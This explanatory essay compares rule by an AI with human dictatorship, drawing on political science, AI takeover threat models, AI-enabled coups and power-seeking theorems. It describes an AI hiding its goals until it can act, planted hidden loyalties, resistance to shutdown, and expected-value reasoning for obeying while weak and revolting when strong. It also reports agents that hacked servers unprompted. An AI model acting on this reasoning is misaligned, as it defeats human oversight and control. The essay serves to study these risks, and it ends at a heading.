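# AI as a Global Ruler: How Unchecked Machine Control Would Differ from Human Tyranny

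## What it would mean for a machine to rule

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which one or more artificial intelligences (AIs) gain control over human affairs that people cannot take back. Essayists and novelists imagined versions of it long before computers existed, and since the early 2000s philosophers and computer scientists have studied it as a possible result of building machines that outperform people. They often explain the danger by comparing the machine to a dictator, but the comparison is limited because a dictator has a finite lifespan, human appetites and a need for other people's help, and a machine might have none of these.

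A machine and a dictator could both have *unchecked control*, meaning power over others that no one else can remove, overrule or escape. Voters or mutinous soldiers can remove a ruler, courts and parliaments can overrule one, and emigrants can escape one. Even harsh governments have often left one of these options open. No voter or judge could stop the rulers of East Germany, but millions of East Germans left before the government closed the border in Berlin in 1961.

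Unchecked control can be benign and still be what political philosophers call *domination*, which means being subject to a power that can interfere at will, whether or not it does. Their usual example is the slave of a kindly master. People under a benevolent ruler whom nobody can remove are in the same position, however well they live.

### The singleton

Unchecked control can exist in a household or a prison. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term *singleton* for the largest scale. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the division of territory. A government that can only tax and administer lasts until a stronger rival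 or a revolution arrives, while an agency that could only protect itself would be impossible to depose but would not govern anything.

The definition does not specify who or what the agency is. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a friendly superintelligent machine, and he allowed even for a universal moral code that enforces itself. A machine singleton might act only to guarantee security or a few other background conditions, so that people would hardly notice it in daily life. Bostrom thought a good singleton could end arms races and other problems that independent powers cannot solve among themselves. But he also recognised that a bad singleton would have no neighbours, and so would escape the pressures that can correct a state today. A state that ruins its economy may fall behind its competitors, suffer invasion, lose its people to emigration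 or learn from a neighbour's success.

A singleton and unchecked control are different things. In a democratic world republic, the institutions would be supreme, but voters could still dismiss officials, so no official would have unchecked control. A dictator may have nearly unchecked control inside one country, while foreign armies and open borders remain a threat. The two coincide when the agency at the top of the world answers to nobody, and people cannot escape it because no other country exists outside its rule.

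Such an order might begin with a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate every rival. Bostrom thought a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology (the proposed construction of objects molecule by molecule) could provide this lead, because the leader could use the breakthrough to stop others from catching up. The order might then persist through *lock-in*, in which a regime or set of values becomes so entrenched that it is very unlikely to change.

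### Capable machines and their goals

The machine in these arguments is usually a *superintelligence*, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. No released system meets that description. But AI agents, programs that pursue long tasks with little supervision, can already act together in ways their makers did not plan. In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing unexpectedly found a way to communicate, got onto the internet and spent days hacking the servers of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models.

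*Alignment* means getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers or users intend, and an AI that pursues others is *misaligned*. The word is also used more loosely, and Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, separated three uses: making a system do its tasks reliably, keeping it from worsening social ills, and preventing it from taking over. They argued that progress on one can set back another. A model that makes fewer factual errors is more reliable, but if its goals are wrong, it may also be harder to oversee. The fear of takeover rests largely on *instrumental convergence*, the claim that very different goals make the same means useful, among them survival, resources and power. If that is right, an AI could seek power without anyone programming it to.

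Alignment in this sense doesn't settle whose intentions an AI should follow. An AI that faithfully carries out an aspiring despot's plans is perfectly aligned with its user. Completely solving the technical problem would remove the danger of a machine pursuing its own goals, but it would also give that despot a more dependable tool.

### Three cases and a test

"Ruled by AI" could describe three different worlds. In an *AI takeover*, the machine holds control. In a *human takeover*, a person or small group uses AI to hold control. In *gradual disempowerment*, people lose influence step by step as machines take over work and decisions, without anyone seizing power.

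Gradual disempowerment is the hardest idea to fit to the picture of a dictator, because it may not involve one. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by defining control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Under this definition, people can lose control without an AI gaining it. If automated systems disrupt a food supply so badly that a population can no longer reliably feed itself, that population has lost control of something it cares about, even though no machine governs it. The paper also treats control as relative to the people in question and to the level of the goal, so a family may run its own home and have no say over the state.

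Whether the human at the top or the AI rules depends on whose decision would stand if they disagreed. Disagreement here means that the human orders one course of action and the system, left to itself, would take another. It does not imply that the system has an inner life.

Imagine a president whose ministries, police and army all run on one AI system. It drafts the budgets, assigns the patrols and relays orders to every unit. The president decides to withdraw a garrison from a border town, but the system's plan calls for keeping the soldiers there.

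If the garrison leaves, the president's decision has stood, and the AI is an instrument. The president is still not a tyrant if courts, a legislature or voters can overrule or remove the president, because then nobody holds unchecked control. If they cannot, this is a human takeover.

If the garrison stays, the president may try to switch the AI off. But if every officer who could cut its power receives orders through it, and the president's command never reaches them, then the AI rules and the president is a figurehead who may still give speeches.

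Now suppose that the president never gives the order. For years the president has signed whatever the system drafted. No one on the staff remembers how to plan a withdrawal, and the only reports from the border come from the system. The law still allows a refusal, but refusing would halt pensions and police dispatch along with the garrison's supplies, so nobody refuses. The test gives no clear answer in this case, which is an example of gradual disempowerment, because the human decision still exists on paper but people have lost the practical ability to make it.

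The test depends on what would happen in a conflict, which makes it hard to apply from outside. A long record of obedience is weak evidence, since a misaligned system would have reason to comply for as long as humans could still stop it. Jha and colleagues note that researchers call a version of this worry "deceptive alignment," in which the system hides its real objective until it can pursue it without interference. A system that chooses what the president reads could also prevent most disagreements from arising. The answer can change over time, since a president who wins every conflict now may lose one after dismissing everyone able to run the country without the machine.

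### From Butler to the OpenAI emails

The earliest well-known account of machine rule describes a gradual, unplanned transfer of power. In 1863 Samuel Butler, an English writer living in New Zealand, published *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to the Christchurch newspaper The Press, under the name Cellarius. Butler argued that people were creating their own successors by improving machines a little every day, and that humans would eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. He expected the machines to treat people kindly because they would need people for maintenance and reproduction. The machines in the letter never revolt. They gain supremacy as a by-product of people tending them out of self-interest.

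Butler's remedy was to destroy every machine at once. If his readers objected that this was impossible, he replied, they had proved that their servitude had already begun and that they were "absolutely acquiescent" in their bondage. His reply works much like the test above. The letter is satire, and its natural history of steam engines is no evidence about computers, but his argument about dependence does not rely on the satire. The power to overrule machines is worth very little if people depend on them too much to use it.

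Alan Turing, a mathematician and founder of computer science, took up the idea in a 1951 talk. Jha and colleagues recount that he spoke of thinking machines that would "outstrip our feeble powers" and "take control", an outcome he linked to Butler's novel *Erewhon*. Neither man gave much thought to the machine's owner. K. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology, did consider the owner in the 1980s, when he discussed the threat from machines separately from the threat from states, but public debate soon conflated the two again.

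Elon Musk, the businessman behind Tesla and SpaceX and a co-founder of OpenAI, did much to mix the idea of rule by AI with that of rule by the people who control it. Leaf (2017), in *Elon Musk Fears A.I*, recalled an interview from the previous year in which Musk raised the prospect of life under a despotic AI, then added "or the people controlling the computer". According to Live Science's *Elon Musk Worries That AI Research Will Create an 'Immortal Dictator'*, he warned in a documentary released in April 2018 that a company or small group with a "godlike" superintelligence could take over the world. He also warned that an AI, unlike an evil human dictator, would never die and would become "an immortal dictator". The first warning is about a human takeover and the second is about an AI takeover. Musk's preferred remedy, which Daily Sabah reported as a "democratized" AI, addresses only the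 first, because spreading a technology widely may keep any one firm from ruling with it but does not in itself make the AI controllable.

The founders of OpenAI had already argued about this in private. They set up the company in 2015 as a nonprofit to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that would outperform humans, for everyone's benefit. They did so partly because they feared DeepMind, a rival laboratory owned by Google and led by Demis Hassabis. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016* quotes a 2016 email in which Musk complained of DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy". The "one mind" could be a machine's or Hassabis's.

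In the autumn of 2017 OpenAI's founders negotiated over a new for-profit company. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly, and he proposed a board of sixteen on which he would have a quarter of the influence. On 20 September two of the other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, objected in an email (published in full in OpenAI, 2024) that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". It was therefore a bad idea, they argued, to build "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to", and Musk replied nine minutes later that discussions were over.

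By the test, the dictatorship in this email is a human one. Control over the AGI is worth fighting for only if the AGI obeys, and in this part of their argument Sutskever and Brockman assumed it would. They objected to domination in the strict sense, meaning what Musk would be able to do, whatever he intended. They also rejected his assurance that their greatest power was their ability to leave. Once the company was on track to AGI, they argued, it would matter more than any individual, so a resignation would no longer check anyone. The same founders also worried about the machine. In notes of a call that month, which appear in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Sutskever suggested a mission statement saying that the company should minimise existential risk "by building friendly AGI".

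Musk later sued OpenAI, accusing its leaders of betraying its charitable purpose, and OpenAI (2025) quoted the email in its counterclaims. At the trial in spring 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the jury that "we didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). He recalled that the co-founders had asked Musk what would happen to his control when he died, and that Musk had suggested it might pass to his children. According to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), Altman also claimed that Musk said he wanted control only in the early days but would not sign a contract to that effect. Altman was a defendant describing an opponent, so his memory of these conversations deserves less weight than the emails. Musk testified that his stake should have reflected his position as OpenAI's largest backer.

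The court never settled which account was right. On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding and dismissed the claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The Decoder (2026) reported that the jurors had considered only the time limit, not the allegations themselves. Musk called this a "calendar technicality" and promised to appeal, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

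## Why human tyrants need other people, and whether an AI would

When Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk in 2017, they doubted that his colleagues' freedom to resign would restrain him for long. Few rulers of countries have been able to ignore their subordinates in this way. A dictator needs other people to patrol the capital, collect taxes, run the railways and spy on people, and any of them might stop.

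An order to arrest an opponent takes effect only if the police obey it. They obey partly for their pay, which comes from taxes that officials collect from people who work, and partly because they fear their officers. The officers, in turn, fear the ruler only as long as they expect one another to stay loyal. Much of a dictator's power therefore depends on people's guesses about what everyone else will do, and it can collapse within days if those guesses change.

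### The price of loyalty

*Selectorate theory* is an attempt to explain what a ruler must provide in return for this obedience. *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) bases the theory on two groups. The *selectorate* is everyone who has some chance of becoming one of the ruler's essential supporters. The *winning coalition* is the part of the selectorate whose support keeps the ruler in office. If its members go over to a rival and the ruler cannot quickly replace them, the ruler falls. Every adult in Saddam Hussein's Iraq could vote, but Hussein depended on the Republican Guard and a small group of kinsmen.

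A ruler can reward a coalition of supporters with private goods, such as bribes and immunity from the law, that only its members enjoy. Public goods, such as courts and clean water, benefit everyone. Bueno de Mesquita explained in a talk recorded in Harvard Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability* that the ruler has to give the coalition just enough that its members would not do better by joining a rival.

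Suppose a ruler needs 1,000 supporters from a selectorate of one million people, and the country's yearly revenue is $1 billion. A rival who also needs 1,000 could promise each of them $1 million by giving away the whole revenue. But if the rival chooses them at random from the selectorate, someone who defects has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being chosen, so the promise is worth only $1,000 on average. The ruler can match it by paying each supporter $1,000, which costs $1 million in total and leaves $999 million to spend on anything else.

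If the ruler needs 500,000 supporters, the rival can promise each of them only $2,000. A defector has an even chance of a place in the rival's coalition, so the promise is again worth $1,000, and matching it for all of them costs $500 million. In this example, the ruler always pays out a share of revenue equal to the coalition's share of the selectorate, so a smaller coalition costs less.

The size of the coalition also affects everyone outside it. If a water system costs $300 million and is worth $1,000 to each citizen, the ruler with 500,000 supporters saves $200 million by building it instead of giving them the same value in cash, which would cost $500 million. The ruler with 1,000 supporters could give them that value in cash for only $1 million.

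The arithmetic is crude because it ignores ideology and friendship, and because a general whose tanks the rival needs tonight can demand a guaranteed place, which raises the price of loyalty. But it does explain Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' finding that leaders who produce poverty and misery keep their jobs much longer than leaders who make their countries richer.

Loyalty also takes time to build. *Political Life Cycles* (Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, 2026) starts from the fact that a new ruler accepts help from almost anyone and only gradually learns whom to trust. Fidel Castro's first cabinet had 21 ministers in 1959, and six were gone by the end of 1960. Supporters who expect a purge put less value on promises of future rewards, so a new ruler has to pay them more now. Those who survive for years can expect to stay, so they become willing to put down revolts for less pay.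 In this model, the ruler also spends on the general population to make revolt less attractive.

A ruler who needed no supporters would have no coalition to pay, so building the water system would no longer save money. Fear of a revolt would then be the only reason in the theory to spend anything on the public.

### What fear hides from the ruler

A ruler who pays his supporters still doesn't know what they think of him. Wintrobe (1998), in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, pointed out that a dictator cannot know whether people worship him sincerely or because he commands it. His example is the emperor Nero, who proudly played the lyre in musical contests. Greek cities began sending him every prize they had, and he concluded that only the Greeks really listened to music. The dilemma is that people who fear a ruler hide their discontent, so a more frightening ruler knows less about what they think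 and has more reason to feel insecure.

On 21 December 1989 the Romanian leader Nicolae Ceaușescu addressed a crowd that Communist Party officials had gathered in Bucharest. The crowd jeered him, and he was visibly shocked. The army went over to the protesters the next day, and he was dead within four days of the speech. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) opens with this scene, then uses a model to examine whether repression makes rulers less secure.

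In the model a ruler decides whether to mobilise the security forces, which is costly, and an opposition then decides whether to challenge him. A challenge succeeds only if he is unpopular and has not mobilised. Neither side knows how popular he is, but both see how people behave in public. If he is popular, people always show support. If he is unpopular, they still show support with probability *q*, which rises with repression. When *p* is the chance that he was popular to begin with, a cheering crowd raises that chance to

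p / (p + (1 − p)q).

Take a ruler with a 40 percent chance of being popular. If repression is light and *q*, the chance that people would cheer an unpopular ruler, is 10 percent, cheering raises the chance that he is popular to 87 percent, and the opposition will probably leave him alone. If *q* is 50 percent, cheering raises the chance to only 57 percent. The opposition may now decide to act, so the ruler must either pay for an expensive mobilisation that might be unnecessary or risk relying on the cheering to deter them. If *q* is 90 percent, cheering raises the chance only to 43 percent. But a ruler this repressive already has large security forces on the payroll, so he mobilises them every time because it costs little.

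Wintrobe's dilemma is therefore worst for moderately repressive rulers. A very repressive ruler never finds out what people think, but survives because he has enough force to treat every crowd as hostile. AI could free a ruler from the dilemma in the same way, by making force easier to use, even if it revealed no one's thoughts. However, the model assumes that the security forces obey once the ruler has mobilised them, and Ceaușescu's army did not.

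### How dictators have lost power

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik studied the 303 authoritarian leaders who held power for at least a day and lost it by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups, in which members of the regime or its army turn on the leader, removed 68 percent of them. Popular uprisings removed 11 percent and foreign intervention 5 percent. Another 10 percent gave way to public pressure for democracy, and assassins killed 7 percent.

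These figures leave out leaders who died naturally or left office under the regime's own rules, so they do not mean that two-thirds of all dictators fall to coups. *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival* cites two other counts. In one, coups account for 246 of 374 irregular exits, or 66 percent, which is close to Svolik's result. The other covers every kind of exit from power in autocracies, and there coups are still the most common kind but account for about a third of the total.

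Coups have also become rarer since the Cold War. According to Lawfare's *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, military regimes made up 38 percent of autocracies between 1940 and 1990 but less than 10 percent by the 2010s, and coups are the main way such regimes change leaders. But soldiers still seized power in Mali, Guinea, Burkina Faso and Niger between 2020 and 2023.

Even so, separating coups from uprisings probably understates how much rulers depend on their helpers. Unarmed crowds rarely defeat an army that is willing to shoot them, and many uprisings succeeded because soldiers refused to shoot.

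### Replacing the helpers one group at a time

If a ruler first replaces the soldiers with armed drones and robots that obey every order, no soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd. No officer can lead troops in a coup either, which is the most common way dictators fall in Svolik's data. Uprisings also become much harder to win, because protesters can no longer hope to win over the soldiers. Rulers have often hired foreign soldiers for the same reason, since foreigners have fewer ties to the crowd.

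Human officials can lose files, leak plans, resign, or carry out an order so slowly that it fails. They can also use their powers for their own ends. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes how local officials in the Chinese province of Henan reportedly turned depositors' COVID-19 health codes red in 2022 to stop them from travelling there to protest over a banking scandal. An obedient AI administration would remove the ruler's risk of sabotage by officials. It would also leave fewer potential witnesses, since any official who knows about a crime might later testify to it.

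Informers are harder to replace, because Wintrobe's problem remains when the listener is a machine. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem". People under repression behave strategically, which makes their data less useful for training an AI. Anastasopoulos and Lian add a statistical difficulty. If a system that is 99 percent accurate scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats, it will probably catch all ten but also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one alert in a thousand is correct. The police can either ignore the alerts or pursue them and make thousands of new enemies.

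Better systems can change this arithmetic by lowering the error rate, so Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far when they conclude that no amount of processing power can change it. If the system wrongly flagged one innocent person in 100,000 instead of one in 100, it would produce about ten false alerts along with the ten correct ones. They also argue that alerts pile up while human analysts check them, but a ruler with plenty of AI labour could have machines do the checking. Their other two arguments are stronger. People learn to avoid whatever the system looks for, and officials and vendors falsify the data that go into it. Replacing the officials with AI might fix the falsification, but people would still have good reason to hide what they think.

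Iran shows why it matters which human jobs a regime automates first. The government installed AI cameras to catch women who broke the dress code, but Anastasopoulos and Lian report that the cameras did not stop the disobedience or keep millions of people from joining an uprising in January 2026. The regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and the death toll may have exceeded thirty thousand. Although it had automated some of its surveillance, it still needed people to do the killing, and enough of them agreed to do it.

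The last group is workers, who can strike. A state that depends on their taxes and skills also has a reason to keep them healthy and educated. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, argued that capable AI and humanoid robots would end this dependence, because national output and military strength would no longer depend on population size. The elite would then have an incentive to undo reforms such as public education, and no incentive to support people whose jobs had disappeared. Drexler had similarly written in the 1980s that states with advanced machines could discard people. Carvalho presents this as an extreme possibility, but selectorate theory supports the same conclusion, since a ruler who needs no coalition and fears no revolt has no self-interested reason to provide public goods.

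A ruler who had replaced all four groups would still face foreign states, which could invade or impose a blockade. People inside the country could still sabotage equipment, but they could no longer weaken the regime by refusing to work for it.

### A coup with very few people

A human ruler could also use AI to depend less on other people. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues on this basis that a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize a state. A traditional coup needs many participants, any of whom may refuse or inform on the others. The paper describes three ways AI could reduce that number.

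The simplest way for a head of state to rule with less help from other people might be to replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to the leader alone and follow even illegal orders. Human soldiers usually swear an oath to a constitution or a country, and some take it seriously. An AI system need not have any such commitment unless somebody builds one in. The leader could also replace people gradually and cite efficiency or national security, so that no single purchase would look like a coup.

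Leaders could also exploit *hidden loyalties*. A system with a hidden loyalty appears to serve its official users but secretly advances someone else's interests. A senior person at an AI company might train a hidden loyalty into a model that the company then sells to the army and the police. The model would behave normally in tests and daily work until it was time to act. Very few people would need to know about the loyalty, so very few could reveal it. AI systems already help build their successors, and a model with a hidden loyalty could pass it on to later models, including ones trained after the conspirator had left the company.

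The third route is exclusive access. If a few people controlled AI far ahead of everyone else's, they could set huge numbers of copies to work on strategy, hacking or new weapons. They would not need to win over the existing army if they could disable its communications or build a better one.

These are arguments about the future, since nobody has yet carried out such a coup. Each route has a different weakness. A loyal AI workforce could help someone seize power only after a government has given AI systems control of weapons or essential administration. Hidden loyalties have to go undetected in tests by people who may be looking for them. Exclusive access disappears if rivals catch up within months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) also treats human takeover as a danger separate from misaligned AI. It recommends keeping advanced AI available to many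 parties and spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries.

AI developers could instead try to give the machines some of the reluctance that human helpers have. Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* describes how the company wants its AI model, Claude, to behave. It compares Claude to a soldier who might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, and asks it to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, notes that Claude is asked to refuse "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself."

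If the training works, this would restore part of the check that is lost when AI replaces human soldiers. But Anthropic wrote the document for its general-access models and says that some of its specialised models do not fully fit it. A would-be dictator would also look for a model that wouldn't refuse, or train one. Human soldiers decide separately, while a million copies of one model are likely to reach the same decision. They might all refuse, which no human army has managed, but a single flaw in the training could make them all obey.

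### One helper in place of thousands

A human ruler with obedient AI would escape most of the same checks as an AI ruler, because neither would have to fear mutiny, strikes or leaks from a human staff. Ruling without human helpers therefore does not by itself make an AI ruler different from a human one.

The person would still have one helper, the AI. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that anyone staging such a coup would have to trust the AI to seize power and could not easily use humans to control it at the same time. This would make a takeover very easy for a misaligned system. The plotter has already removed the officers and officials who might have noticed the machines doing something other than what the plotter wanted, so a human takeover could turn into an AI takeover during the coup or years later.

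Selectorate theory suggests that a dictator's supporters stay loyal largely because the dictator can replace them. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues explain that almost any Soviet citizen had a tiny chance of political prominence, so the leadership could always find substitutes for disloyal supporters. A ruler whose army, police and ministries all run on one AI system depends on a single supporter and has no substitute for it. This matters only if the system has goals of its own, in which case it could have more leverage over the ruler than a general, who can be replaced.

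As with the president and the garrison, the ruler could not tell from a record of obedience which situation he was in. Rulers in the model by Melnick and colleagues have the same difficulty with human supporters, who do whatever they think will please the ruler. Running several independent systems that check one another would help, but the ruler would then have to keep them from combining against him.

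An AI ruler would have no such master-and-servant problem at the top. It also has no single body for an assassin to kill, while a human ruler with a robot army can still be poisoned. But the AI would depend on physical things that humans do not need to stay alive.

### Chips, electricity and repair

AI software runs on chips in data centres, which need constant electricity and cooling. A post on the blog of the research group AI Impacts argues that an AI that killed all humans would destroy itself, because people run the power plants and make the spare parts. According to the post, GPUs, the chips that run most advanced AI, last about five to seven years.

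An AI that lost its human workers would face a power shortage long before its chips wore out. Without people to operate it, a power grid would probably fail within days or weeks. Data centres have backup generators, but these need fuel and maintenance. The AI would therefore have to replace the grid operators and repair crews almost immediately, but would have a few years to replace the chip industry.

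Chips are harder to make than electricity. Their supply chain spans the world, each step has only a few important companies, and much of the necessary knowledge exists only in workers' heads. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest patterns on the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of those chips. An AI could probably manage with a simpler industry. Human manufacturers chose their methods to keep costs down, but an AI that only needed to survive might use slower machines that are much easier to build, such as ones that draw circuits with electron beams. It could make up for their slowness by building very large numbers of them. It would still need electricity and robots while it built the factories.

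Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, has proposed a standard for when this dependence would end. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she defines self-sufficient AI as systems integrated with factories, mines, chip plants and robots so that they need no human labour, mental or physical, to keep growing their own population. If a plague killed everyone, such systems could keep their power plants running, repair whatever broke and mine the materials to expand. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, judged that AI could plausibly become self-sufficient within five to ten years of January 2026.

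AI in 2026 is far from meeting this standard. It can do much of the design and planning, but robots cannot take over the varied physical work of maintaining a grid, mining ore and running a chip plant. An AI that gained control now would need millions of people to keep working, which would give it a strong reason not to kill them.

An AI that depended on human workers might still be able to rule them, as slaveholders ruled the people whose labour they depended on. Workers have power over a ruler only if they can stop work together and survive the consequences. A power station crew that cuts off electricity to an AI may also cut it off to hospitals and water pumps. Many workers might not know they were working for an AI. A mine can sell ore to a company that pays on time without anyone asking whether a human makes the decisions there.

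An AI ruler in 2026 would resemble a traditional dictator more than most descriptions of AI takeover suggest. Its winning coalition would include grid operators, chip engineers and the people who guard them, and it would have to pay or frighten them into staying. They could sabotage the equipment or secretly plan to shut the AI down. A human ruler who governed through AI would need the same people for the same reason, although if the chips failed, he would lose his power but not necessarily his life. As robots improve, both kinds of ruler would need fewer of these workers.

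### Would an AI's copies stay loyal?

One AI system would probably govern through many copies of itself. The essay *AI could defeat all of us combined*, published on the blog Cold Takes, argues that even AIs with roughly human abilities could be dangerous, because they could outnumber people and have the advantage if they coordinated. It estimates that whoever trained the first such system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year. Whether an AI ruler would have a loyalty problem therefore depends on whether its copies would cooperate.

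There are good reasons to think copies of an AI would cooperate with one another. A general can gain by overthrowing a president because only one of them can hold the office. But if an AI's goal is to bring about some state of the world, such as filling a desert with solar panels, every copy has that same goal, and it makes no difference which copy is in charge. Copies may also be able to predict one another unusually well. A copy considering a betrayal would know that others in the same position would probably reach the same conclusion, so it could not expect to be the only traitor. Two copies can also compare their stored parameters (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) to confirm that they are identical, which human conspirators cannot do.

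The argument fails if each copy's goal refers to that copy itself. Suppose training has produced a system that aims to maximise its own score. Every copy's goal is then worded the same way, but each copy is trying to raise a different score, so they may compete for whatever raises it, as identical twins might if both wanted the throne.

Copies can also become different. One that has spent a year running a port has different records and instructions from one that has spent a year running a prison, and further training would change their parameters too. Comparing parameters shows that two copies started out the same, but not whether someone has given one of them false information or secret orders. People can make use of the differences between copies by assigning one to watch another. If a rival planted a hidden loyalty in some of the copies, the AI ruler would face the danger that Davidson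 and his co-authors describe for human governments.

Nobody has observed a large population of AI copies running anything for years, so the evidence is thin. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 cooperated without being told to, but they did so for days on a limited task and never had to divide lasting power. Cooperation still seems the safer assumption for copies of one model with a shared goal, and it would give an AI ruler a more reliable staff than any human dictator has had.

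Replacing itself with a more capable successor would be harder for the AI than copying itself, because it would have to make sure the successor kept the same goals. This is the alignment problem, which human developers have not yet solved. An AI with strong competitors might have to risk building a successor with different goals in order to keep up. A singleton would have no competitors, so it could put off building a successor for as long as its existing copies were good enough.

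## Why an AI might seek control

An AI that could rule without human helpers would still need a reason to rule. In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes wrote that people attack one another for gain, for safety and for reputation. A tyrant may act on all three, and often on a wish for revenge as well. The main argument that an AI would seek control relies only on gain and safety, which matter to anything with a goal because resources help it succeed and opponents can make it fail. Reputation and revenge matter only to something that cares what others think of it or have done to it.

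A "goal" here is whatever outcome a system's choices steer towards. A chess program has the goal of winning in this sense, though it presumably doesn't enjoy winning.

### Means that suit almost any goal

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that, unless its designers took great care, a chess-playing robot would resist anyone who tried to switch it off, break into other computers to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for people's safety. This behavior would follow from the goal of winning, because the robot can't win games while it is off, and with more computers it can search more moves.

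Bostrom developed this into the general thesis of instrumental convergence in a 2012 paper and in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). His list of useful means includes survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He argued that most intelligent agents would likely pursue these because they help with many different goals.

He paired this with the *orthogonality thesis*, which the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises as the claim that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with any type of goal. A machine could be far cleverer than any person and still devote itself to computing the digits of pi. Its intelligence would not lead it to conclude that this was a waste of time.

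An AI whose goal is to cover a desert with solar panels will fail if someone switches it off. By that goal, being retrained to plant trees there would be about as bad. More money and factories would let it build more panels. People who can cancel its orders threaten all of this, so controlling them would be useful to the AI even though it isn't hostile to them.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) treats the human power to overrule a machine as something that lowers the expected value of the machine's plans, whatever its goal is. Suppose a plan is worth 100 points to an AI, and there is a 10 percent chance that people will cancel it. The plan is then worth 90 points on average, and getting rid of the veto would be worth another 10. But if an attempt to get rid of the veto has a 20 percent chance of failing, and failure means shutdown and no points, the attempt is worth only 80 points, so the AI does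 better to leave the veto alone. If the chance of failure falls to 1 percent, the attempt is worth 99 points. An AI can therefore obey people when it is weak and revolt when it is strong, even if its goal is the same in both cases.

This arithmetic assumes that the veto only hinders the machine. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues described a machine that can also benefit from a veto. Its goal is to give people what they want, but it is unsure what that is. If a person reaches for the switch, the machine learns that its plan was probably a mistake, so it has a reason to let the person switch it off. A machine that is certain of its goal has the strongest incentive to resist.

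### Three preferences out of four

Omohundro and Bostrom argued informally that an AI might seek control. Turner, Smith and colleagues formalized this argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019).

Suppose a robot can either shut down forever or stay on and settle permanently in a library, a workshop or a garden. The four outcomes are worth 10, 6, 3 and 1 points to the robot, but we don't know which outcome has which value. Shutdown gets the 10 in six of the 24 possible assignments, and one of the three places gets it in the other 18, so staying on is best for three quarters of the robot's possible preferences. The result would be the same for any four different numbers. If staying on led to 999 possible outcomes, shutdown would be best for only one preference in a thousand.

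Turner and colleagues make the same kind of count with reward functions, which assign a number to each state of the world. They take any reward function and shuffle which state gets which number. If the outcomes available after one action include a copy of those available after another, the first action is best for at least as many of the shuffled versions. In their example, the video game Pac-Man, the game enters a single final state when a ghost catches the player, while a living player can still reach thousands of others. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them are very different from the game's real scoring system.

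They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. The power of a state *s* is

(1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s) − R(s)].

V\*(s) is the most reward an agent can collect starting from *s*, and R(s) is the reward for being in *s*, which the formula subtracts because the agent can no longer affect it. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to later rewards, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit. E is the average over all the reward functions the agent might have. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent with one possible outcome has a power of 1/2, one with two to choose from has 2/3, and one with three has 3/4. The robot therefore has more power when it stays on, whatever its reward function.

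*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) distinguishes three degrees to which a means can be convergent. It is weakly convergent if an agent with random preferences is at least as likely to choose it as the alternative, strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose it, and absolutely convergent if the agent is almost certain to choose it. With three rooms, staying on is strictly convergent. Many warnings about AI takeover require something close to absolute convergence.

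The theorem applies to agents that always find the best course of action in a fully observable world with a finite number of states. No real system is like that, although Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to carry over. The word "most" refers to a count of shuffled reward functions, not to the chance that a developer would build an AI with one of them. The step from avoiding shutdown to taking resources from everyone else is a conjecture, and Turner and colleagues say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others.

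### From avoiding shutdown to taking over

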